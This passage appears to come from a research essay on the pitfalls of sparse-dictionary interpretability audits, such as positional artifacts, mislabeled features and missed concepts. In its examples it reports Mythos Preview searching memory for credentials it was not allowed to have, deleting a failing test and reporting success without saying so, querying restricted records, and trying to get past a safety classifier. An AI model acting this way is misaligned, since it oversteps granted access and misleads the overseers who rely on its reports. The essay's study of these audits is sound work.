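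The difference comes from how often each kind of feature reaches the shortlist. About 72% of the tiles did (47 of 65), compared with 0.1% of the other features (3 of 3,007). If $p$ is the share of artifacts in the dictionary, $s_A$ the fraction of artifacts that reach the shortlist and $s_O$ the fraction of other features that do, then artifacts make up this share of the shortlist:

$$\frac{p\,s_A}{p\,s_A + (1-p)\,s_O} = \frac{0.021 \times 0.72}{0.021 \times 0.72 + 0.979 \times 0.001} \approx 94\%.$$

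A low overall artifact rate is therefore weak evidence of how many artifacts are on a shortlist. The rate limits only their total number, and 65 artifacts are enough to fill a list of 50. The roughly 50 positional features that Chughtai and Lau found in a GPT-2 dictionary could also fill such a list, although they were only 0.2% of the dictionary's features. Whether they would reach the shortlist depends on how an auditor ranks features.

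Delisle and Tan's shortlist came from zeroing features. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sometimes used gradients instead, which estimate how much a small change in a feature would change the output. Delisle and Tan tested a similar ranking, which multiplies each activation by its gradient. The table shows the share of features that recur in another training run:

| Model | Whole dictionary | Top 50 by zeroing | Top 50 by gradient | Top 50 by gradient, PC1 removed |
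|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 12.5% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 94.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 17.0% | 93.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 45.5% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.1% | 92.0% | 16.0% | 46.5% |

The two Gemma models seem unaffected when features are ranked by zeroing them, but affected when they are ranked by gradient. In Gemma 2 9B, removing PC1 before training only partly solves the problem, so something else must also contribute. These rankings cover many ordinary texts, so the percentages may not apply to an audit that ranks features for a single output.

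How often the top features recur also depends on the sparsity rule. In models with a dominant PC1, they recurred less often than average in dictionaries trained with TopK, BatchTopK or JumpReLU. In all eight models tested, 95% to 100% of the top 50 recurred when the dictionaries were trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used ReLU with an L1 penalty for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic reports the layer of the Mythos Preview dictionary but not its size or sparsity rule, so outsiders cannot judge how exposed it is to such artifacts.

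However, a recurring feature is not necessarily semantic. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to their GPT-2 dictionaries, nearly all of the top 50 features recurred, but 73% of them were still partly aligned with PC1.

Audits that compare models can have the same problem. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two sets of activations at once, such as from two layers or two versions of a model. In crosscoders for Pythia-1.4B, only 3% to 4% of the 50 most important features recurred in another run, compared with 83% to 93% when the first principal component (PC1) was removed from both inputs.

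### Labels written without positions

Auditors need to label the features they shortlist. Templeton and colleagues illustrate each feature with short excerpts from the 20 texts that activate it most. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe an automated method in which a language model compares texts that activate a feature strongly with texts that activate it weakly. An excerpt shows the words around an activation but not their position in the document, unless the pipeline adds that information, so the fifth token of a document can look the same as the five-thousandth.

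Suppose a feature is active on tokens 2 to 10 of every document, regardless of content, and 60% of the documents are news reports that open with a place and a date. In a sample of 20 excerpts, about 12 will show a dateline, so "datelines in news reports" is a natural label.

The usual test of a label would not expose the mistake. If only 2% of the inactive passages contain a dateline, someone who predicts activity from the label will be right on 60% of the active passages and 98% of the inactive ones. The average is 79%, which is a respectable score even though the label is wrong. Dictionaries for random networks can also score well, and both results are reasons to give explanation scores little weight.

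Printing each excerpt's position would make the pattern obvious, because 20 activations within the first ten tokens of long documents are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The test could also take its inactive passages from the openings of documents. There would be none for this feature, which would show that it tracks position.

A feature can also depend on the next word. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) studied how Gemma 2 2B completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". One feature was active only on the word "is", so a label based on this prompt alone might be "the verb 'is'". In related prompts, it was also active on "the" and "as", most strongly on "the" just before "capital". Birardi and Paulo labeled it as a feature that promotes the output "capital". But in two of the prompts the next word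 was "Austin", so even this label may be too narrow.

### What tracing and steering can test

Birardi and Paulo began with an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another and the output. The graph for the Dallas prompt contained 1,182 features. They grouped 458 of these by how the features responded to related prompts, which produced eight groups with labels such as "Texas" and "say Austin".

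To test the labels, they suppressed the groups for one state, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model then named the second state's capital. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers and 4.2% for the features with the most influence in the graph. The comparison somewhat favors the labeled groups because a pair counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked. In other subjects, the labeled groups succeeded in 18.9% to 77.8% of pairs.

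The result shows that a feature's influence is a poor guide to its content, but the influential features were not necessarily artifacts. They could represent something that all the prompts share, such as a request for a capital. Changing such a feature would not replace one city with another.

Steering can support a label even when the result is unexpected. In one session, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it was not supposed to have. When Anthropic amplified a feature labeled "unsafe and risky code", the model searched less. It often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. Suppressing the feature also reduced the search, but the model then did the task by ordinary means.

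Anthropic concludes that the feature represents both the action and a negative judgment of it. The model's explanation that the task was unsafe is good evidence that the feature has semantic content. A disturbance unrelated to meaning might also have stopped the search, but it would be unlikely to produce that explanation.

Steering may have no effect because the shortlist of features is full of artifacts. In Delisle and Tan's verb-switching test, steering with the original top 50 features never worked in three of the models. When they dropped the features aligned with PC1 and chose from the next most important ones in the same dictionaries, steering succeeded in 9.0% of cases in GPT-2, 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B and 4.2% in Qwen 2.5 7B. These rates are still low, but someone who tried only the original shortlist might have concluded that the dictionaries contained nothing useful for the task.

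### False reports and missed concepts

An audit can miss a concept that the model represents or report one that it doesn't. Mislabeling a positional feature leads to a false report. The evidence that this happens in real audits is indirect, because it comes from experiments on public models and dictionaries. These experiments show how the error could arise but do not re-examine the conclusions of a developer's audit.

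Templeton and colleagues warn against a related mistake, which is to infer a model's behavior from a correctly labeled feature alone. A model can have a feature for lies because it has learned what lying is, so the feature doesn't show that the model lies.

Concepts are easiest to miss when a dictionary explains nearly all the variance. Templeton and colleagues report that their dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves obvious room for missing concepts. Delisle and Tan's Qwen dictionaries explained 99.96%. But in that model, a concept that accounts for 1% of the variance outside PC1 accounts for only about 0.001% of the total, so a dictionary could lose the concept entirely with almost no change in its score.

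Anthropic describes a likely case of a missed concept, though it does not trace the miss to PC1. Mythos Preview had to make some failing tests pass without changing the test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Anthropic examined the session with an activation verbalizer, a model that describes activations in words. On about 10% of tokens, the descriptions mentioned a grader who might check the work. Features for rule-breaking were active, but Anthropic found none for awareness of a grader.

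Either the dictionary lacked the concept or the verbalizer invented it, which Anthropic acknowledges the verbalizer can do. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here because its descriptions were consistent across so many tokens, and suspects the dictionary was too small to have learned the feature. Anthropic did not test whether this awareness affected the model's behavior.

If a dictionary can lack a relevant feature, the absence of feature activity is weak evidence that the model is not representing anything concerning. In one session, Mythos Preview was not allowed to read database records that contained the answer to its task, but it ran a search that was too broad and returned the answer anyway. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggested to Anthropic that the model had retrieved the answer by accident.

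The inference is more convincing because features for cheating and for having privileged information became active as soon as the answer appeared, which shows that the dictionary had features for related concepts. The dictionary could still have lacked a feature for planning to find the answer.

### Features as hypotheses

One reply to these concerns is that an auditor can use a feature as a source of ideas without trusting it. Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for. They accept that dictionaries often do worse than simpler methods when the concept is known in advance. In one evaluation of 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on features did no better than classifiers trained on the original activations.

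One study examined why some news headlines attract more readers. The researchers trained a dictionary on numerical representations of headlines, selected the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests attract more readers. To test a hypothesis, a researcher can have the headlines labeled for that concept and compare the labels with engagement. This test doesn't use the feature's activations, so an unreliable feature does not affect the result.

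This is a good defense for studies of text. If a positional feature leads researchers to suspect that datelines make articles popular, a count of articles with datelines will usually refute the idea. If the count supports it, the correlation is real, even though the feature did not track datelines.

The quality of the shortlist still matters. Suppose an auditor tests 50 hypotheses, of which 47 are false because they come from mislabeled artifacts. If the auditor wrongly accepts 5% of false hypotheses and correctly accepts 80% of true ones, about 2.4 of each will be accepted on average, so about half of the accepted hypotheses will be wrong. With 3 false hypotheses and 47 true ones, fewer than 1% of those accepted would be wrong. Testing also cannot recover a concept that no feature suggested.

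Claims about what a model represents are harder to test with labeled transcripts, because nobody can label a transcript for guilt that the model represents but does not express. Checking such a claim requires either reading the activations with another method or changing the input.

When Mythos Preview tried to get around a safety classifier, Anthropic compared the model's active features with an activation verbalizer's descriptions. Features for policy violations and secrecy were active, although the text mentioned neither. But the descriptions suggested that the model represented its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the model's avoidance of a check, not a belief that avoiding it was wrong.

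Both methods read the same model's activations, so a signal such as position could mislead both. Changing the input is a more independent check. In the case of the emptied files, an auditor could add an instruction that explicitly permits the model to empty them. If the "guilt" feature were just as active with permission as without it, its activity would not be evidence that the model thought it was doing something wrong.
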